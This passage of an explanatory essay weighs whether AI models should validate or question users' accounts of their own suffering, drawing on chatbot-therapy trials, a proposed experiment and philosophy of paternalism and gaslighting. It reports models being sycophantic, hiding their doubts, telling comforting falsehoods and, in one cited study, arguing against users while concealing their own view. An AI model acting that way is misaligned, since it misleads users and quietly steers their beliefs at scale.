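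The chatbot reached 40 in only 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists. In the six highest-quality human studies, the difference was close to zero (0.08 standard deviations) and not statistically significant.

The chatbot's skills were more uneven than the averages suggest. Dolan reports that it did better than human therapists at empathy, validation and collaboration, but was less reliable at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to discover things for themselves and adapting its techniques to the individual. The last three skills matter most for questioning an explanation. The job-loss user might get a warm and well-organised session about low self-esteem when they needed somebody to ask who else the firm had dismissed.

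The comparison with humans is rough. The raters knew they were reading a chatbot's transcripts, and the human scores came from other studies with different clients. The scale was also designed for recordings, in which raters can hear the therapist's voice. Herbener told Dolan that tests of chatbots may also need to measure sycophancy, because challenging clients' beliefs is often important for change.

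*TherapyGym* (2026) found similar strengths in eight language models, using another model to score their short conversations with simulated patients. They did best on understanding and interpersonal skill, and less well on structuring a session and setting tasks. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes a comparison in which a psychiatrist consistently scored higher than ChatGPT at therapy by text. The comparison covered only one psychiatrist and a model that newer ones have since replaced.

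An assistant's skill also doesn't guarantee that people get better. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI for mental health. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more with the AI than in comparison groups, but under a stricter statistical method the range of plausible values included zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for longer than three months.

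Some individual trials report better results. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, reports that adults with clinically significant symptoms improved more with a generative chatbot than on a waiting list. But the chatbot offered a whole treatment, so the trial can't isolate the effect of questioning a person's explanation of their distress.

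### The missing trial

None of these studies compares questioning with sympathy in people who came only to talk. The closest is the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found no difference in participants' emotional well-being across its three assistants. But the neutral assistant offered no validation, and the researchers suggested the topics.

A better trial would recruit people who already use a general-purpose assistant and who bring up a recent setback without any prompting from the researchers. The same model would answer everyone, with one of three instructions chosen at random:

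- **Validate:** acknowledge the feeling and leave the cause alone.
- **Ask:** acknowledge the feeling, then ask open questions about what happened.
- **Offer an alternative:** acknowledge the feeling, then suggest another possible cause and say how uncertain it is.

All three kinds of reply should be about equally warm and long. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of extra sympathy for the effect of questioning. Human raters would also need to read a sample of conversations to check that the model followed its instructions, since the "validate" replies could easily end up endorsing the user's account. People in danger, including anyone describing abuse or suicidal thoughts, should get appropriate help instead of a randomly chosen reply.

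The researchers should measure distress before the conversation and again after a month and three months. A survey at the end of the chat would be a poor substitute, because any benefit might not last. Menzel and colleagues mention a study of 12 short digital programmes for depression. Nearly all of them helped immediately, but only two still had an effect after four weeks. The researchers should also ask what people now believe about the cause, whether they felt dismissed, and what they have done since, because someone might feel no better but have started applying for jobs.

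The trial would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

That is nearly 1,200 people across the three groups. If a third dropped out, as in the breakup trial, the researchers would have to start with more than 1,700.

Even a trial of that size could miss benefits and harms that cancel out if the researchers looked only at averages. Suppose half the users are right about the cause of their suffering and half are wrong. If offering an alternative explanation lowers distress by 0.2 standard deviations for those who are wrong and raises it by 0.2 for those who are right, the average effect is zero.

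To detect this, researchers would need to know whose explanation was true, which is usually impossible. They could partly solve the problem by recruiting people who lost their jobs in large layoffs where the employer had disclosed how it chose whom to dismiss. If a firm dismissed everyone hired in the last two years, "I'm not cut out for this kind of work" is probably the wrong explanation for why a recent hire lost their job. If the firm chose by performance scores, that explanation is more plausible.

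Consent would also be awkward, because people who have been warned that the assistant may question their explanation are no longer users who came only to talk. Researchers could instead ask for permission to vary the assistant's style of reply and explain the details afterwards, much as Wilson and Linville did with their worried students. But participants would then have agreed only to join a study, not to let an assistant try to change their minds.

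## Is it paternalistic to question a person's account of their own suffering?

Researchers need people's permission before they test what happens when an assistant questions their explanations of their suffering. Outside a trial, an assistant can do this to anyone who mentions, say, a lost job, and most users will never have agreed to it. Even if the assistant is right about the cause, some users could fairly object that it had no right to try to improve their beliefs.

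### Testing the five replies

According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you treat someone paternalistically if you interfere with their liberty or autonomy, by acting or failing to act, without their consent and only because you think it will be good for them. Lying clearly counts as interference, and so does withholding information that someone has a right to have.

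The job-loss user hasn't consented to anything, so the other two conditions decide the matter.

| Kind of reply | Not paternalistic if the assistant... | Paternalistic if the assistant... |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | has grounds to think the user is right | doubts the account but agrees to spare their feelings |
| Validate only | has no view about the cause | has a relevant doubt and hides it for the user's own good |
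| Ask | would accept any answer | has already picked the answer and is secretly leading the user to it |
| Offer an alternative | says how likely the other cause is | leaves out facts that favour the user's account, to cheer them up |
| Contradict | has good evidence and gives it | denies the account because a denial is comforting |

None of the five is paternalistic in itself. Open disagreement leaves the user free to think what they like, while warm agreement can be a lie told for their benefit. Dworkin notes that some such lies are meant to affect a person's mood rather than their choices, as when a doctor hides a fatal illness from a patient to prevent depression. "It wasn't your work" may also be meant only to affect the user's mood, but they will probably rely on it when deciding which jobs to apply for.

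It is harder to say whether silence is paternalistic, because that depends on whether the user has a right to hear the assistant's doubt. A patient usually has a right to their diagnosis. A chatbot's hunch about a firm it has never seen is worth much less, so the user has only a weak claim to hear it unless they ask, "Do you think it was me?"

Some philosophers define interference more widely. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* includes interference with a person's decision-making as well as with their liberty to act, so an unwelcome suggestion might qualify, though it would be a mild case. Dworkin discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A "soft" paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage. An assistant that asks who else lost their job interferes less than that, because it doesn't stop the user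 from doing anything.

### Steering beliefs for the sake of truth

In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that someone who controls the evidence may sometimes withhold part of it if this makes other people more likely to believe the truth. For example, a judge might keep evidence from a jury because jurors would give it too much weight. Philosophers call this *epistemic paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. Jackson points out in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that it can also involve stressing one consideration over another, choosing the order in which people hear the evidence, or telling them something they would rather not know.

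An assistant could try to defend itself with Goldman's argument. Suppose it emphasizes the layoffs and never mentions that people often lose their jobs for missing deadlines, because a depressed user would give the deadlines too much weight. But it has little idea whether this particular user would.

The assistant's motive is also suspect. Jackson doubts that people often interfere purely for the sake of truth. We care what jurors believe because we want the innocent to go free, and an assistant that plays up the layoffs is probably trying to make the user feel better. Goldman's principle doesn't cover interference meant to comfort. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, whose work Jackson discusses, allows interference only when the reasons to do with truth and the other reasons support the same action. Those reasons agree for the recent hire whose firm lost its biggest client, but truth and comfort conflict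 for the user with three years of poor reviews. The assistant may not know which of these users it is talking to.

### When giving reasons is an insult

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone honest reasons can still be disrespectful. Galley (2026) retells Tsai's main example in *The Ethics of Persuasion*. Claire has just been accepted to several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes, and has a month to choose. That evening her father, Peter, presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials to get her to pick law, and he isn't open to changing his own mind.

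Even if everything Peter shows her is true, Tsai objects that Peter acts out of distrust in her ability to gather and weigh evidence, lets her see this distrust, and intrudes before she can work the question out for herself. An assistant could do the same by answering the job-loss user's two sentences with six reasons good workers lose their jobs. The user has had months to think about it and has probably considered most of them.

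Galley replies that the problem is how Peter goes about it. Everyone depends on other people for information, so a little distrust isn't an insult. Peter could have pointed out one article that Claire might have missed, admitted that the decision was hers, and listened to her reasons. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, another reply to Tsai, agrees that giving someone reasons can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong when done against the person's will. On that view, the six reasons would be fine if the user had asked for them.

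In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall argues that people keep some beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends. A persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive, one who mentions them is uncivil, and one who quietly works around them is manipulative, so good manners may not be enough to avoid disrespect. Marshall writes about politics but notes that the argument also applies to beliefs people maintain because of self-destructive drives, as in severe depression.

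Suppose the user who lost their job blames themselves because it is less frightening than believing that any job can vanish at any time. An assistant that recites facts about layoffs doesn't address that fear. If it says, "You only believe that because it makes you feel in control," it is being rude and guessing. Marshall claims only that such persuasion involves some disrespect, which other considerations can outweigh. Of the three faults, incivility is the easiest for an assistant to avoid, because it can discuss what happened at the firm without discussing the user's psychology.

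### Saying nothing can be condescending too

In Galley's own main example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner. His waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David would happily give his arguments to students, but he decides that Rebecca is incapable of following them and says nothing. Galley thinks his silence is paternalistic. David could instead have assumed that she had made a mistake, as anyone can, and offered her the evidence.

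Galley discusses moral beliefs, and Rebecca's choice affects her child. But the point also applies well to an assistant that notices a gap in a depressed user's account and hides it because depressed people supposedly can't reason. The specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, similarly calls withholding help on the assumption that a person can't handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken".

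Galley makes an exception for people who keep quiet for reasons other than distrust, such as being tired or wanting to drink their coffee. An assistant can likewise choose not to question the cause because the user seems to want company, or because they lost their job that morning and the question can wait.

Some people in distress would welcome having their account questioned. One of the chatbot users whom Vecchione and colleagues followed wished the chatbot would push back more. In online discussions quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people complained that AI reinforces users' beliefs instead of challenging them, though these complaints were mostly about spiritual questions. These comments don't show how common the wish to be challenged is.

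### The case for believing people

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) described *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Carel and Kidd (2014) argue in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* that this often happens to people who are ill. They cite Elyn Saks, who went to an emergency room with a brain haemorrhage. A friend who had seen her psychotic before insisted that this was different, but the staff sent Saks home once they discovered her psychiatric history. Saks also describes a psychiatric patient who went for weeks with a broken back because nobody took the pain seriously.

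Doubting a person's account of their suffering can lead to more doubt. Carel and Kidd suggest that patients whom doctors ignore become more emotional and less sure of themselves, which makes them seem even less reliable. If a user mentions depression and says that their exhaustion feels physical, an assistant could contribute to this by replying with an explanation of how depression causes tiredness.

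But testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a listener can doubt someone without it. A rough test for prejudice is whether the assistant would ask the same question of a user who described their job in the same words but never mentioned feeling low. Carel and Kidd also accept that listeners can believe people too readily, as when patients feign illness and receive a lot of medical attention before anyone realizes. They think doctors deserve special authority when reading a CT scan but not when deciding where a patient should die. Similarly, an assistant has some authority on how firms usually choose whom to dismiss, much less on what happened at this firm, and none on how much it hurts.

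The concern that people should be believed about their suffering can also be a reason to question them. Carel and Kidd describe patients who take on other people's prejudice and give their own testimony less weight. A user who writes "I'm just lazy" may be repeating what their family said for years about an undiagnosed illness. If so, an assistant that accepts the explanation is accepting the family's judgement. Fricker also described *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people struggle to make sense of their experience because their society lacks the concept they need. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, a woman whose boss kept touching her might have concluded that she was oversensitive. Someone who offered her the concept would have helped her a great deal by questioning her explanation.

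### What separates gaslighting from disagreement

In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, Gregory wants jewels hidden in his wife Paula's house. When he searches the attic at night, the gaslights in the rest of the house dim. He tells Paula she is imagining the dimming. He also hides things and blames her memory, until she no longer trusts her own mind. In *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, Spear (2019) uses the film to examine the philosopher Kate Abramson's theory of gaslighting.

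According to Kate Abramson (2014), a gaslighter can't tolerate disagreement and tries to undermine his target so completely that "she has nowhere left to stand from which to disagree". In her later book *On Gaslighting*, she says he aims to make the target feel incapable of reasoning, perceiving or reacting appropriately.

Someone who disagrees honestly disputes a claim, such as why a firm let somebody go, without questioning the other person's ability to think clearly. An honest critic also considers new evidence, whereas a gaslighter, as Abramson describes him, responds to it by widening the attack and hinting that the relationship will suffer unless the other person gives in. Robin Stern, a psychologist who has written a book on gaslighting, complained to Fortune that people misuse the word for ordinary disagreement.

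Abramson thinks gaslighting works mainly through such threats, not through evidence. Spear objects that Gregory persuades Paula largely with fabricated evidence, which works because she trusts him. This dispute matters for assistants because a chatbot can't easily threaten to end a relationship, but many users do trust it. If it keeps telling a user "that's your depression talking", it may wear down their confidence in their own judgement. This wouldn't strictly be gaslighting unless the assistant had that aim, but it might harm the user just as much. Asking "Could the layoffs explain it?" carries much less of this risk, because the user can answer without defending their sanity.

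The film also shows why respecting someone can require questioning their explanation. Once Gregory has convinced her, Paula might tell an assistant, "I keep seeing the lights go dim because I'm losing my mind." An assistant that agreed would be helping Gregory. It would do better to believe that the lights went dim and question her explanation.

### What is different about an assistant

A therapist's clients expect questions about their beliefs. But people use a general-purpose assistant to fix spreadsheets, plan meals and talk about their marriages, so there is no agreement on whether it should act like a counsellor, a friend or a reference book. A user who wanted one of these may reasonably resent getting another.

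A therapist who oversteps can lose their licence, and a friend may have to apologise, but an assistant faces neither consequence. Its maker may be sued if somebody comes to serious harm, but hardly anyone will sue over a less serious mistake, such as a chatbot wrongly persuading them that they were good at sales.

An assistant also knows little about the person, so it has reason to ask before suggesting anything. Knowing more would create a different problem. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from their interactions, warns that users may dislike being "perceived" by an AI, particularly if its insights sound critical. The job-loss user, for example, may not want to hear that they explained an earlier job loss in exactly the same way.

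### One model, many people

A model can press a theory about suffering on millions of people, while a friend with the same theory can press it on perhaps a dozen. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested whether models push their own views when people ask for help thinking something through. They gave six models 220 contested questions, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. They first made each model choose a side, then asked the question again as a user who leaned one way.

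When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model never mentioned having a view of its own. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 argued for its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 usually reached no verdict. All six models could argue either side when asked to, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training.

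These questions have no correct answer and don't concern why anyone is suffering, so the percentages may not apply to causal explanations. But if a model did tend to suggest, say, burnout or a difficult childhood, it would push all its users towards the same explanation, mostly without telling them. Suppose 100,000 people ask why they lost their jobs, and 30,000 of them were bad at the work. Their friends would make many different mistakes, but a single assistant that tended to suggest layoffs would give all 30,000 the same wrong suggestion.

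Some evidence suggests that people adopt an assistant's judgements about their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which users repeatedly asked an AI whether their choices about dating, spending or work were all right, and often adopted its moral language. It is unclear whether people's explanations are becoming more alike. A single explanation could spread widely long before chatbots existed, as the "chemical imbalance" theory did.

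Asking what happened may be less objectionable if the assistant asks every user, because it then isn't judging this one in particular. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that paternalism by the state can be less objectionable than paternalism between individuals, partly because general laws don't single anyone out. But citizens can read a law and vote against the people who made it, while a user sees only a reply that seems personal and may take it that way.

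For an assistant that talks to many people, asking open questions is probably safer than suggesting explanations, because the same open question gets different answers from different people. "What happened in the weeks before?" could bring up layoffs, deadlines or a quarrel with a manager. "Were there layoffs?" is narrower, and asking everyone that could lead people to blame layoffs more often than they should.

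### Asking for permission

An assistant could ask, "Do you want to think about why this happened, or just talk?" If the user chooses to think about why, Dworkin's second condition no longer holds, so the questions that follow aren't paternalistic. Marshall also thinks fully informed, rational consent can remove some or all of the disrespect from persuasion.

Consent in a chat will rarely be that well informed. As Jackson notes, it isn't clear what people have to consent to. A user who agrees to think about the causes may expect to discuss the economy, not to wonder whether they exasperated their colleagues. The assistant could be more specific and say, "I wonder if something besides your work played a part. Shall we go into that?" This tells the user what they are agreeing to, but it reveals part of the suggestion before they have agreed.

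Influencing someone can still work when you're open about the purpose. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much after they learned that the researchers had chosen it because defaults usually work. This is only mildly reassuring, though, because reconsidering why you lost your job is very different from leaving a default in place.

The question has other drawbacks. It suggests that the user's explanation is open to doubt, which may hurt if their family has never believed them. It leaves out people who want neither option, such as someone who would like help with their CV. Anyone who talks to an assistant most evenings would also soon tire of it. But users can answer in two words and lose little by declining, so it is often worth asking once.

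A person's consent doesn't justify everything a therapist or AI assistant might do. Many clients who recovered doubtful memories of abuse had presumably agreed to explore their childhoods, but their agreement didn't make the memories accurate. Similarly, a user who writes, "Just tell me it wasn't my fault," has asked for comfort and may even have agreed to a lie, but could still make decisions as if the lie were true.

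A user's request not to be questioned also has limits. If someone believes that they are being poisoned and is about to go and confront their neighbours about it, the assistant doesn't have to go along with their wish to "just talk", because the neighbours haven't agreed to the risk. Dworkin mentions an argument that, because we know we are prone to depression, we might all agree in advance to brief interference to prevent suicide. That argument supports asking a user who may kill themselves whether they are in danger, even if they have said they don't want questions.
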